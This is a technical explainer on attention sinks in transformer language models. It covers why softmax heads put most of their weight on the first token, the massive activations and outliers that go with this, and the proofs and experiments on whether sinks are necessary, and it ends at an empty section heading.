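# Softmax normalisation, dominant tokens and the implicit scaling of attention

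## Softmax attention and the tokens that dominate it

Language models such as Llama, Qwen and GPT are transformers, which are neural networks that read a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Transformers pass information between tokens through attention. For each token, the model computes weights over that token and all earlier ones, then mixes their contents in those proportions. In most trained models, a large part of the weight unexpectedly goes to one or two tokens that carry almost no information, usually the first token, rather than to the words that matter for the prediction.

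Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, called such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, traced the pattern back to 2019 papers that used the terms "null attention" and "no-op", meaning that a head writes nothing, or almost nothing, into the model's running state. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, surveyed over 200 studies and identified a sink by its very large weight and little information. The large weight alone would not be odd, since a head may have good reason to favour a particular word.

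### How one attention head works

For each token $i$ the model holds a vector $h_i$ of $d$ numbers, the token's hidden state ($d$ is 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B). Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. This running sum is the residual stream. In the usual design, called pre-norm, a block does not read $h_i$ directly. It reads a copy divided by its root mean square, an operation called RMSNorm:

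$$x_i = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert}$$

Models also multiply each dimension by a learned gain. The formula omits this gain, as does *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), because it can be folded into the next matrix.

An attention head has three learned matrices, which turn each $x_i$ into a query, a key and a value vector:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i,\qquad k_i = W_K x_i,\qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

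The attention logit $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. Softmax turns the logits into attention weights $a_{ij}$, and the head's output $o_i$ is the weighted average of the value vectors:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},\qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{s_{im}}},\qquad o_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The sums stop at $i$ because attention in these models is causal: a token cannot read what comes after it. (Most current models also rotate queries and keys according to position before taking the dot product, which changes nothing below.)

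Softmax makes every attention weight positive, and the weights of one query sum to exactly one. The weights depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 4, 0 and 0 give the same weights as logits of −6, −10 and −10, about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. A query that matches every key badly therefore still distributes a full unit of weight. The first token can attend only to itself, so $a_{11} = 1$ in every head.

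A layer runs many heads side by side (32 in LLaMA2-7B). An output matrix $W_O^{(n)}$ for each head $n$ brings its result back to $d$ dimensions, and the layer adds the results to the residual stream. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \sum_n W_O^{(n)} o_i^{(n)},\qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x_i)\odot W_{\text{up}}x_i\big)$$

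In the second step, $x_i$ is the normalised version of the updated $h_i$. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to near zero.

### What happens when the first tokens go missing

When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of past tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, and an obvious way to limit its size is to keep only the most recent entries. Xiao and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, using a cache of 1,024 entries. They measured perplexity, where a value of 5 corresponds to a choice among five equally likely next tokens.

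Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, which means the model had stopped working. It fell to 5.40 when the cache held the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020. To test whether the meaning of those four tokens mattered, Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four linebreaks. Perplexity was still only 5.60, so position accounts for nearly all of the effect.

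Their explanation follows from the softmax formula. The first tokens contribute a large part of the denominator, so dropping them increases every other weight. If they held 80 per cent of a head's weight, the other weights rise fivefold, to levels outside the range the later layers were trained on.

Dropping the initial tokens from the cache harms some models much more than others. Keeping four of them lowered perplexity from 3,360 to 9.59 in Llama-2-7B, from 460 to 15 in MPT-7B, and from 17.9 to 12.1 in Falcon-7B. Llama-2-7B needed several initial tokens, since keeping only one left its perplexity at 11.88. Xiao and colleagues suspect that this is because its training texts did not all begin with the same token. They trained a 160-million-parameter model with one learned token at the start of every sample, and keeping that single token was then enough (18.01). This is thin evidence, since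 an ordinary model of the same size reached 18.49 with one initial token and 18.05 with two.

### Massive activations and small value vectors

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the hidden states of sink tokens in the residual stream also contain individual values far larger than the rest. They count a value as a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. The largest was 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, against a median of 0.2, and 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B, against a median of 0.3. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in the hidden state of a short prompt qualified.

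Those four activations have fixed locations, in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the first token and of the first full stop or newline. They appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and then fade. From layer 3 onward, attention concentrates on the same two tokens. LLaMA2-13B has massive activations on the first token only, whereas in Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B they also occur on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of".

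As with the linebreaks, the identity of the first token hardly matters. Shangwen Sun and colleagues (2026) put each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary in first position, and 31,887 of them developed massive activations. These activations also occur in newer and larger models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports them in six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families.

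Sink tokens have unusually small value vectors despite their large hidden states. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call this a value-state drain and show it in Llama 3.1 8B alongside the sink and the large hidden state. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found the same in LLaMA3-8B, where the first token's key vector is also short. The first token still has high logits because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens.

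A large attention weight on a small value vector adds little to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that works this way. The head puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and on the start-of-text token otherwise. Of the value vectors they plot, the apostrophe's is the largest and the start token's is the smallest.

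The first token's value vector is small but not zero. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that, in a model of 124 million parameters, its average length is 0.42 times that of later tokens' value vectors. The model has only a mild sink, with 6 per cent of the attention weight on the first position, so the shrinkage does not depend on an extreme sink.

### How researchers measure a sink

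The most common measure is the sink ratio of Gu and colleagues. For each head they average the weight that all $T$ queries give to the first token,

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i1},$$

and then report the share of heads, over all layers, for which $\alpha_1$ exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. They use $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$. By this measure GPT2-XL scores 77 per cent, LLaMA2-7B 92, Mistral-7B 97 and LLaMA3-8B 99.

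Replacing natural text with random tokens lowers the figures only to between 70 and 91 per cent. They fall to zero for the Mistral and LLaMA models when the input is a single token repeated 64 times. In those models every copy ends up with the same hidden state, including the massive activations, so the attention weight spreads over all of them. The figure for GPT2-XL stays at 62 per cent because its learned position vectors still make the copies different.

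The ratio depends heavily on the threshold. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.3 to 0.4 in Qwen3-4B, with the first layer left out, lowers the ratio from 70 to 61 per cent. Barbero and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.8 and still found 46 per cent of heads above the threshold in Llama 3.1 8B, 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B model. Ratios from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same threshold and text length.

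A plainer measure is the average attention weight. On web text, *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that the first token receives 52 per cent of all attention and has the largest weight in 76 per cent of query–head pairs. Barbero and colleagues report that it receives almost 80 per cent for a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B. Attention is similarly concentrated in recent models that also process images. In most of the full-attention models that *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) covers, one text token receives 62 to 77 per cent of the attention from the user's question. In one of these models, InternVL3-8B, that token is a newline in the system prompt, which a measure tied to the first position would miss.

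Newer architectures complicate the count further. Some layers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS read only a window of recent tokens, and *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) points out that a first token outside the window therefore gets zero weight by construction. Three quarters of the layers in Kimi K3 use linear attention, which produces no distribution over positions, so *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) restricts the measure to the other 24 layers. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, still shows the sink in many heads.

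The usual measure of massive activations is the largest absolute value in any hidden state, which does not always rise and fall with the sink ratio. A 7-billion-parameter model that Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained from scratch had a sink ratio of 46 per cent and a largest activation of 3,818. Without weight decay, a training term that keeps parameters small, the largest activation rose to 12,275 while the sink ratio fell to 34 per cent.

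### A census of outliers in LLaMA2-7B

An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, brought these observations under one definition. An outlier, for them, is a value more than $\tau = 1{,}000$ times the relevant mean:

- An activation outlier is an entry of a hidden state whose magnitude exceeds $\tau$ times the mean magnitude over all tokens and dimensions. They apply the same rule to the vector that $W_{\text{down}}$ takes as input.
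- A weight outlier is an entry of a weight matrix whose magnitude exceeds $\tau$ times the mean magnitude of its row.
- An attention outlier is a token $j$ whose cumulative attention $\sum_i a_{ij}$ exceeds $\tau$ times the mean cumulative attention per token.

Under the last definition, an outlier must receive more than 1,000 units of attention, because each query distributes exactly one unit of weight and the mean cumulative attention is therefore always 1. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the length An and colleagues used, that is an average of about 49 per cent of each query's weight. A text of fewer than 1,000 tokens cannot contain an attention outlier. An and colleagues also speak of outliers in prompts as short as "Summer is warm!", so they must be using the term more loosely there.

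In LLaMA2-7B, activation outliers appear in the layer outputs from the shallow through the middle layers, on the first token and on weak tokens such as the full stop. The inputs to $W_{\text{down}}$ have outliers on the same kinds of token, but only in a few shallow and deep layers. The weight outliers are in the $W_{\text{down}}$ matrices of the second layer and the last two. Attention outliers occur throughout the model and vary widely between heads. Seven other models, including Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA3-8B, showed similar patterns, and fine-tuning for chat barely changed them.

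An and colleagues then checked how often the outliers coincide, using 100 sequences from the RedPajama dataset for the comparison with attention:

| Outliers compared | Where they coincide | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of $W_{\text{down}}$ and its inputs | Feature dimension | 100% |
| Weights of $W_{\text{down}}$ and layer outputs | Feature dimension | 100% |
| Inputs to $W_{\text{down}}$ and layer outputs | Token position | 100% |
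| Layer outputs and attention | Token position | 95% |

On average across heads and sequences, 95 per cent of tokens with activation outliers are also attention outliers. This figure does not measure how many attention outliers lack activation outliers.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with the stated threshold. LLaMA2-7B normally has two tokens with massive activations, and both can pass 1,000 units only in a head that gives them nearly 98 per cent of its weight together. Yet An and colleagues report attention outliers ranging from 20 to 95 per cent across heads and tokens. Either the threshold was looser in practice or the average obscures something. The result is safer to read as "almost always the same tokens" than as a precise rate.

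The outliers coincide, but that does not show what causes them or whether they do anything useful. An and colleagues attribute them to softmax, which makes each head's weights sum to one, so a head with little to contribute must still put its weight somewhere. In their account, training produces a dominant token to take that weight, and massive activations follow as a side effect. They also argue that the dominant token works as a scale factor, an input-dependent number that multiplies a head's whole output without changing the relative weights of the tokens it reads.

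Either claim could be true without the other. Softmax might force heads to put weight on some token even if the amount serves no purpose, or a model might regulate its heads through a dominant token that arose for reasons unrelated to the sum. One can test the first claim by training models whose attention weights need not sum to one and checking for sinks. To test the second, one can give a model an explicit scale factor and check whether it still develops a dominant token, and whether another addition, such as a constant bias, would have had the same effect.

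## The argument that a head with nothing to add must concentrate its attention

The argument that softmax causes dominant tokens predates An and colleagues. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, set it out while working on quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. Extreme activations make this hard, because a scale wide enough to include them rounds off the ordinary values. Their explanation of where such activations come from amounts to five premises:

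1. For some tokens, the best thing a head can write to the residual stream is nothing, or almost nothing.
2. The head's attention weights must sum to one even then.
3. So the head puts its weight on a token whose value vector is near zero.
4. To take nearly all the weight, that token needs a logit far above the others.
5. Normalisation shrinks large values before attention reads them, so earlier layers must produce extreme activations to create the gap.

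Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so they argue that the gradient always pushes the outliers to grow and that longer training makes them larger.

Softmax attention weights sum to one by definition. The other premises concern what trained models need and which solutions training produces, and each could be false even if the others are true.

### Evidence from BERT and vision transformers

BERT is an older language model that reads text in both directions and puts a separator token after each segment. Bondarenko and colleagues fine-tuned its 12-layer version to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They recorded outliers in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11, defined as values more than six standard deviations from the mean. Over 97 per cent were at separators, full stops and commas. All of them fell in seven of the 768 dimensions, mostly in numbers 180 and 720.

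They assign these two dimensions to heads 3 and 12, since each of BERT's 12 heads corresponds to 64 consecutive dimensions. This link is loose, because every head takes all 768 dimensions as input through its own matrices, and an output matrix mixes the results. Still, the attention patterns they plot for both heads fit the argument. On some inputs, head 3 puts almost all its weight on separators and punctuation, whose value vectors are small, so it adds little more than noise. On others, it leaves some weight on ordinary tokens and updates only part of the text.

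A small vision transformer, which reads an image as a sequence of square patches, showed a similar pattern. Over 99 per cent of its outliers fell in ten dimensions, mainly dimensions 43 and 48, which Bondarenko and colleagues assign to head 1. The outlier patches tended to lie near the edges of the image, where there is usually only background. In the image they analyse most closely, head 1 of layer 12 gave most of its weight to the patches that had outliers in the output of layer 11. Those patches had smaller value vectors than the rest, but not as close to zero as in BERT, which Bondarenko and colleagues suggest is because the model was too small or trained too briefly.

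Su and colleagues credit this work with first identifying the combination of heavy attention and near-zero values. But this combination is a correlation observed in trained models, and it would also appear if the large activations had come first and the heads had later come to use them.

### How large the logit gap must be

Suppose one key has a logit $M$ above all the others, and the others are equal. Its attention weight among $n$ visible keys, and the gap needed for a given weight, are

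$$a = \frac{e^{M}}{e^{M} + n - 1},\qquad M = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} + \ln(n-1).$$

With 1,000 keys, a weight of 0.99 needs a gap of 4.6 + 6.9 = 11.5. Other cases follow from the same formula:

| Logit gap | Weight with 64 keys | With 1,000 keys | With 100,000 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.026 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.0015 |
| 11.5 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
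| 16.1 | 1.00 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

Softmax alone therefore does not make any token dominant. A thousand equal logits give each token a weight of 0.001, and these weights sum to 1. If the favoured key's logit can exceed the others by at most 5, that key gets at most 0.13 of the weight among 1,000 keys and 0.0015 among 100,000. Dominance requires learned parameters that produce a large logit gap, and the gap must grow by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in context to keep the key's weight the same.

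The usual sink ratio uses Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 at 64 tokens, which a token can reach with a gap of only 3.3. The same gap would give that token under 3 per cent of the weight at 1,000 tokens.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a general version of this. Let every logit lie between two fixed numbers that are $\delta$ apart. The numerator of softmax is then at most $e^{\delta}$ times the smallest possible term, and the denominator is at least $n$ times that term. The same reasoning gives a lower bound, so

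$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le a_{ij} \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

With $\delta$ fixed, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the context grows. They call this dispersion. Their main theorem shows that transformers do have such bounds, given four assumptions:

- The input vectors come from a finite set, as they do with a fixed vocabulary.
- The model has a fixed number of layers, each of them a continuous function.
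- The softmax temperature, a number that divides the logits, is above zero.
- The head can attend to the whole context.

The proof bounds the possible values at each layer of the network. The set of inputs is finite, so it is bounded, and a continuous layer maps a closed, bounded range to another closed, bounded range. An attention layer outputs a weighted average of vectors, which stays within their range. Queries, keys and their dot products therefore have bounds that do not depend on the length of the text.

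The theorem applies to sink tokens too, but it does not imply that their weight becomes negligible at practical context lengths. A head that gives its sink token 0.99 of the weight among 1,000 keys still gives it half of the weight among 99,000 keys.

Veličković and colleagues also measured the spread between the highest and lowest logits on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.8 across those of Gemma 7B, where the largest spread was 32.7. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a Gemma 7B head with the average spread could give no token more than 8 per cent of its weight in that file. To give one token half its weight, a head would need a spread of at least 8.3, about one standard deviation above the average, so only a minority of heads could have had a strongly dominant token.

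### Other ways for a head to write nothing

There is good evidence that some heads are useful only on some inputs. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to varied tokens in code but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia articles. Setting its output to zero made the model's predictions much worse on code but hardly changed them on Wikipedia.

It is less clear that such a head needs a token with a near-zero value vector. It could also write nothing if all its value vectors were small, or if they cancelled in the weighted sum.

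If all of the head's value vectors were small, it would have nothing to contribute on code either, because a value vector depends on the token it comes from and not on the query that reads it. Ran-Milo (2026) bases a formal proof on this conflict in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*. A head that never contributes anything has no function to lose, so it can shrink all its values without developing a sink.

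Cancellation is harder to dismiss, because it can bring a head's output to zero without concentrated attention. Two value vectors $v$ and $-v$ with equal weights produce exactly zero, with no logit gap. In a long text, averaging may come close to zero. If 1,000 value vectors of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of about 0.03. With ten tokens it would be about 0.3, so averaging works badly near the start of a text. It also fails if the vectors share a common direction, because averaging does not remove the shared part.

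A formal argument has to exclude such cases by assumption. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) assumes that all value vectors but one have a component of at least $c_1$ along some common direction, and that the remaining vector has length at most $c_0$. For the output to have length at most $\delta$, the remaining token's weight must then be at least $(c_1-\delta)/(c_1+c_0)$. When $c_0$ and $\delta$ are both a twentieth of $c_1$, this bound is 0.90. How closely trained heads meet the assumption is an empirical question.

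Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a result in the other direction. If a sink token $s$ has a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$, the output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, then

$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The other tokens share at most $\varepsilon$ of the weight, which limits how much of the sink's value they can cancel. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and an output of exactly zero, the sink's value can be at most about 1 per cent as long as the longest value. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the bound excludes nothing. So a dominant token must have a small value if the head writes nothing, but the result does not show that the head needs a dominant token to write nothing.

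Guo and colleagues' theory includes a case in which the value vectors cancel exactly. They trained small transformers on sequences of characters in which the model must copy the preceding character after any of three triggers. Everywhere else, the current character alone determines the probabilities of the next one, so the attention head is useful only for copying. In a simplified version of this model, the best solutions include some with a low sink logit, where the first token's value vector offsets all the others. This works because the theory assumes that each character appears a fixed number of times in the context. If the counts varied, one fixed vector could not offset the others in every context. In the experiments, training produced a large sink logit.

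Fesser and colleagues found the same preference in a task designed to test it. A single head reads 32 tokens of random numbers. It must write nothing for some tokens and a specific update for others, so a head that is always inactive fails. In one version, they added an extra token at the first position that carried no input and did not count towards the error. The trained head gave this token 99.29 per cent of its attention weight when it had to write nothing, and 1.22 per cent otherwise. The token's value vector was about 1/125 as long as the others.

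Changing the trained head confirmed what the token does. The error was initially 0.019, and setting the token's value to zero did not raise it. Giving the token an ordinary value raised the error to 0.50, and redirecting attention from it to other tokens raised the error to 0.14. In a related version, sinks formed whether the head had to write nothing for 10 per cent of tokens or for 90 per cent, and they formed fastest at around 50 per cent. However, the design favours a sink because the inputs are random, so no fixed pattern of cancellation works for all of them, and because the first token has no other purpose.

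The evidence from full-sized models is similar but more mixed. Fesser and colleagues changed sink values in trained vision transformers. For one group of sinks, setting the value to zero had little effect on the final representations, but replacing it with an ordinary value disrupted them. Another group had values of normal length, and removing those did change the result, so not every sink serves as a no-op. In language models, *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports a test that sets the first token's value to zero in heads that give it more than 0.75 of their weight, and concludes that the value carries no useful content in those heads.

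### Whether the gap requires extreme activations

The logit is a product of several factors, and a large activation is only one way to increase it. In an example that Fesser and colleagues construct, the sink logit is proportional to $\sigma\gamma$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the combined query and key matrices along one direction and $\gamma$ is the length of the sink token's vector along that direction. Doubling either factor doubles the logit, so a model could produce the gap with larger matrices and ordinary activations.

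Normalisation also limits the effect of a large activation. In LLaMA2-7B, RMSNorm gives every token's vector a length of 64, the square root of 4,096, so no entry can exceed 64 before the learned gain is applied. If the other entries have a root mean square of 0.3, which is consistent with the reported median of 0.2, a single activation of 60 becomes about 61 after normalisation. Raising it to 2,622, the largest value Sun and colleagues found in this model, increases the normalised value by only 5 per cent. The need to remain large after normalisation could therefore explain activations in the tens, but not in the thousands.

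Two of Bondarenko and colleagues' own results show that the size of the outliers depends on more than softmax:

- In OPT-125m, a small language model, they applied weight decay to the gains of the normalisation layers. The largest activation fell from 340 to 88, while perplexity rose only from 15.84 to 15.96.
- In the vision transformer, they added one normalisation layer after the initial embedding of the patches. The largest activation fell from 359 to 81, and accuracy rose slightly.

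The training algorithm also affects whether large hidden states appear. Guo and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on the copying task with Adam, the usual optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. These models developed large hidden states on the first token. Models trained with plain gradient descent did not, but they still had attention sinks. At least in this small model, a head can have a sink without extreme activations.

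### Whether softmax keeps outliers growing

Bondarenko and colleagues are right that softmax never reaches zero, but a non-zero weight does not guarantee a push towards larger outliers. If a head gives its sink token a weight of $a$, the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the sink's logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{\text{sink}}} = a(1-a)\; g\cdot(v_{\text{sink}} - \bar v),$$

where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the head's output and $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the other value vectors. The factor $a(1-a)$ is 0.25 at a weight of one half, 0.0099 at 0.99 and 0.0001 at 0.9999. The remaining factor can be zero or have either sign, and $g$ itself shrinks as the output approaches its best value.

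Growth should therefore slow sharply. In Guo and colleagues' simplified model, the sink logit grows as $\tfrac12\log t$, where $t$ is training time, so total training time must increase about 7.4-fold for the logit to rise by one. In their experiment with a one-layer transformer, the gap levelled off at around 100,000 steps.

But that theory assumes plain gradient descent, and Adam can turn a small but steady gradient into a full-sized step. In OLMo-7B, a language model with published checkpoints, Guo and colleagues found that the first token's hidden state grew linearly throughout training. The attention weight on the sink tokens had levelled off much earlier, at over 0.9 in the layer they examined. The hidden state therefore kept growing as the theory predicts, but the optimiser may have contributed as much to this growth as softmax did.

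Softmax's inability to give a token a weight of exactly zero is also separate from the requirement that the weights sum to one. *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* (2026) points out that sparsemax and entmax, two alternatives to softmax, can give individual tokens a weight of exactly zero, but not all tokens at once.

Bondarenko and colleagues' clipped softmax allows a rough comparison of the two properties. It shifts the attention weights slightly downwards and replaces negative results with zero:

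$$a' = \max\big(0,\ (1-\gamma)\,a + \gamma\big),\qquad \gamma < 0.$$

They trained BERT with this change on texts of up to 128 tokens. With $\gamma = -0.003$, every weight below about 0.003 becomes exactly zero and passes back no gradient. At 128 tokens, a logit gap of 5.3 between the sink and the other tokens is enough to make all the other weights zero. But the largest activation was still 688, compared with 735 with ordinary softmax.

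With $\gamma = -0.03$ it fell to 20. The cutoff is then about 0.03, well above the even share of 1/128 (0.008), so a head can add exactly nothing by spreading its weight evenly. Intermediate values of −0.005, −0.01 and −0.015 gave 407, 198 and 39. The outliers largely disappear once the cutoff exceeds the even share.

Bondarenko and colleagues attribute the improvement to exact zeros. The pattern is more consistent with the fixed sum of attention weights being the cause, since exact zeros were already possible at the setting that barely helped. But the pattern comes from one model, and clipped softmax did not work well in OPT-125m, for reasons they could not explain.

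### What An and colleagues derive

An and colleagues present their version of the argument in an appendix. They argue that the need for a zero update leads to a wide range of logits, and that outliers then spread through the network and concentrate in a few tokens and dimensions. The only step they derive is the formula for the attention weight given above, with its limit as $M$ grows and the number of keys stays fixed. This supports the conditional claim that if a head writes nothing by attending to one token, that token needs a large logit gap. They describe the remaining steps without deriving them, and acknowledge that a complete account would have to include training dynamics.

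Some of these descriptions conflict. According to the appendix, the weighted values must cancel, so attention must be concentrated, but cancellation is a way to avoid concentration. The appendix also attributes steep gradients to the dominant keys, whereas the factor $a(1-a)$ shrinks as a key becomes dominant. Finally, attention in this account passes extreme values to the feed-forward block, which is hard to reconcile with a head that writes almost nothing.

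The account of where outliers appear has a similar gap. An and colleagues reason that first tokens and full stops need little updating, but this does not explain why other tokens would attend to them. They also expect outliers mainly in deeper layers, where attention becomes more selective, but in LLaMA2-7B the massive activations appear in the output of layer 2 of 32.

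## A proof that some tasks require a sink

Ran-Milo proves that, for one particular task, a single softmax head that solves the task accurately enough must put almost all its attention weight on the first token wherever it should output zero. In general, a head can also output zero without concentrating its attention if its value vectors cancel, but the proof rules this out for that task.

### The task

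The task is a simplified version of what the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B does, which is to read the context at certain tokens and otherwise stay inactive. A text has $L$ tokens, each a vector of $n$ numbers, with $L$ at least 4 and $n$ at least 5. Three of the numbers are flags, which mark the first token, a single trigger token, and the remaining "ordinary" tokens. The other numbers are the token's content, drawn independently at random from a continuous distribution, except that the first token's content is all zeros. The trigger is equally likely to be at any position after the first.

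At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens from position 2 up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero. With two content numbers, a text could begin like this:

| Position | Flags (first, trigger, ordinary) | Content | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | zero |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.8, 0.3 | zero |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.1 | flags 0, 0.5, 0.5; content 0.6, 0.2 |
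| 4 | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5, 0.9 | zero |

Ran-Milo defines a model's error $\eta$ as the largest distance between its output and the required output over all possible texts and positions. Good results on common texts therefore cannot make up for a failure on a rare one.

### What Ran-Milo proves

The main theorem concerns models with one layer and one head. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and any small probability $\delta$, there is an error level such that every softmax model with error at or below it gives the first token a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ at all non-trigger positions, in at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of texts. The error level depends on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, $L$, $n$ and the content distribution, but not on how the model was trained.

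The theorem for models with $D$ layers is much weaker. On at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of texts with the trigger at position 3 or later, a sufficiently accurate model must give the first token a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ in at least one layer, at some position other than the first and the trigger. These models consist only of attention layers, with no residual stream or feed-forward blocks.

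The proof for deep models uses only position 2, where a token can attend only to itself and the first token. If every layer leaves at least $\varepsilon$ of the attention weight on the token itself, at least $\varepsilon^D$ of the token remains after $D$ layers, and the proof reaches a contradiction only if the model's error is below roughly that amount. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 32 layers, the error would have to be below about $10^{-32}$, which no training run could reach. At realistic error levels, each of the 32 layers could give the first token only half the weight, which would leave about $2\times10^{-10}$ of the second token.

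The third theorem shows that ReLU attention can solve the task with zero error and without a sink. ReLU attention replaces negative logits with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Ran-Milo's version then divides by the number of visible tokens, excluding the first. Each logit is the query's trigger flag times the sum of the key's trigger and ordinary flags. At the trigger, every token except the first has a logit of 1, so the division gives the exact average. At all other positions, the query's trigger flag is 0, so every weight is 0.

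The division gives some help to ReLU attention, which cannot compute an average by itself. Repeating the text would double a sum but leave an average unchanged. This help hardly weakens the result, since the count used in the division depends only on position and cannot switch the head off. Ran-Milo also notes that the division is unnecessary if the task asks for a sum.

A more serious difficulty is that ReLU differs from softmax in several ways. It allows weights of exactly zero, and the weight of one key does not depend on the logits of the others. Comparing the two is therefore not enough to show which difference removes the sink, but the proof of the single-layer theorem is more specific.

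### Why the weight cannot go to other tokens

Let $V = W_O W_V$ be the combined value and output matrix, so that the head's output at position $i$ is $\sum_k a_{ik} V x_k$. The proof has four steps:

1. At position 1 the head can read only the first token, and it must output zero. So $\lVert V x_1\rVert \le \eta$.
2. Suppose a text begins with the first token and an ordinary token $z$. At position 2, nothing else is visible that could cancel $Vz$, so $a_{22}\lVert Vz\rVert \le 2\eta$. A similar argument with three tokens gives a limit of $4\eta$ for an ordinary token that a later one reads. Longer texts only add keys, which can only lower the existing weights, so these limits hold at any length.
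3. Suppose the head often leaves at least $\varepsilon$ of its weight on tokens other than the first. Some ordinary token $z$ must then have at least a fixed share $\gamma$ of the weight, so $\lVert Vz\rVert \le 4\eta/\gamma$. In other words, $V$ crushes $z$ almost to zero. Because this happens with positive probability, the crushed tokens must include two, $z$ and $z'$, that differ in one content number only, by at least a fixed amount.
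4. Now put $z$ or $z'$ at position 2 and a trigger $t$ at position 3. The required outputs differ, but the head's outputs are both close to a multiple of $Vt$.

For example, let $z$ have the content (0.8, 0.3), $z'$ the content (−0.2, 0.3) and $t$ the content (0.4, 0.1). At the trigger, the head must output the content (0.6, 0.2) after $z$ and (0.1, 0.2) after $z'$, with flags 0, 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases. Two multiples of the same vector with the same non-zero flags are equal, so their contents cannot differ. Ran-Milo's general argument projects out the direction of $Vt$ and compares what is left.

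The four steps cover the positions before the trigger. At later positions, the head could also attend to the trigger. But a trigger at position 2 must be reproduced in the output, so $Vt$ has a length of at least $1-2\eta$, and later tokens can give the trigger a weight of at most $4\eta/(1-2\eta)$. Moving the trigger to the end of the text then puts these positions before it, so the four steps apply to them too.

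The sink falls on the first token because of how Ran-Milo set up the task. The first token has no content and is marked by its own flag, and the zero target at position 1 forces its value towards zero, so unused attention weight can go there with little effect on the output. A language model has to make such a token out of a start marker or an ordinary word, and the theorem does not cover how this happens.

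The theorem requires a very small worst-case error, which also limits what it implies for real models. In the simplest solution, $V$ leaves every token after the first unchanged, so before the trigger the ordinary flag in the output equals the total attention weight on the tokens after the first. Keeping the error below 0.01 therefore requires a weight above 0.99 on the first token, but keeping it below 0.3 requires only a weight above 0.7. Language models minimise an average error over texts and never bring their worst case close to zero, so the theorem does not predict how strong their sinks should be.

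### Which kinds of attention escape the proof

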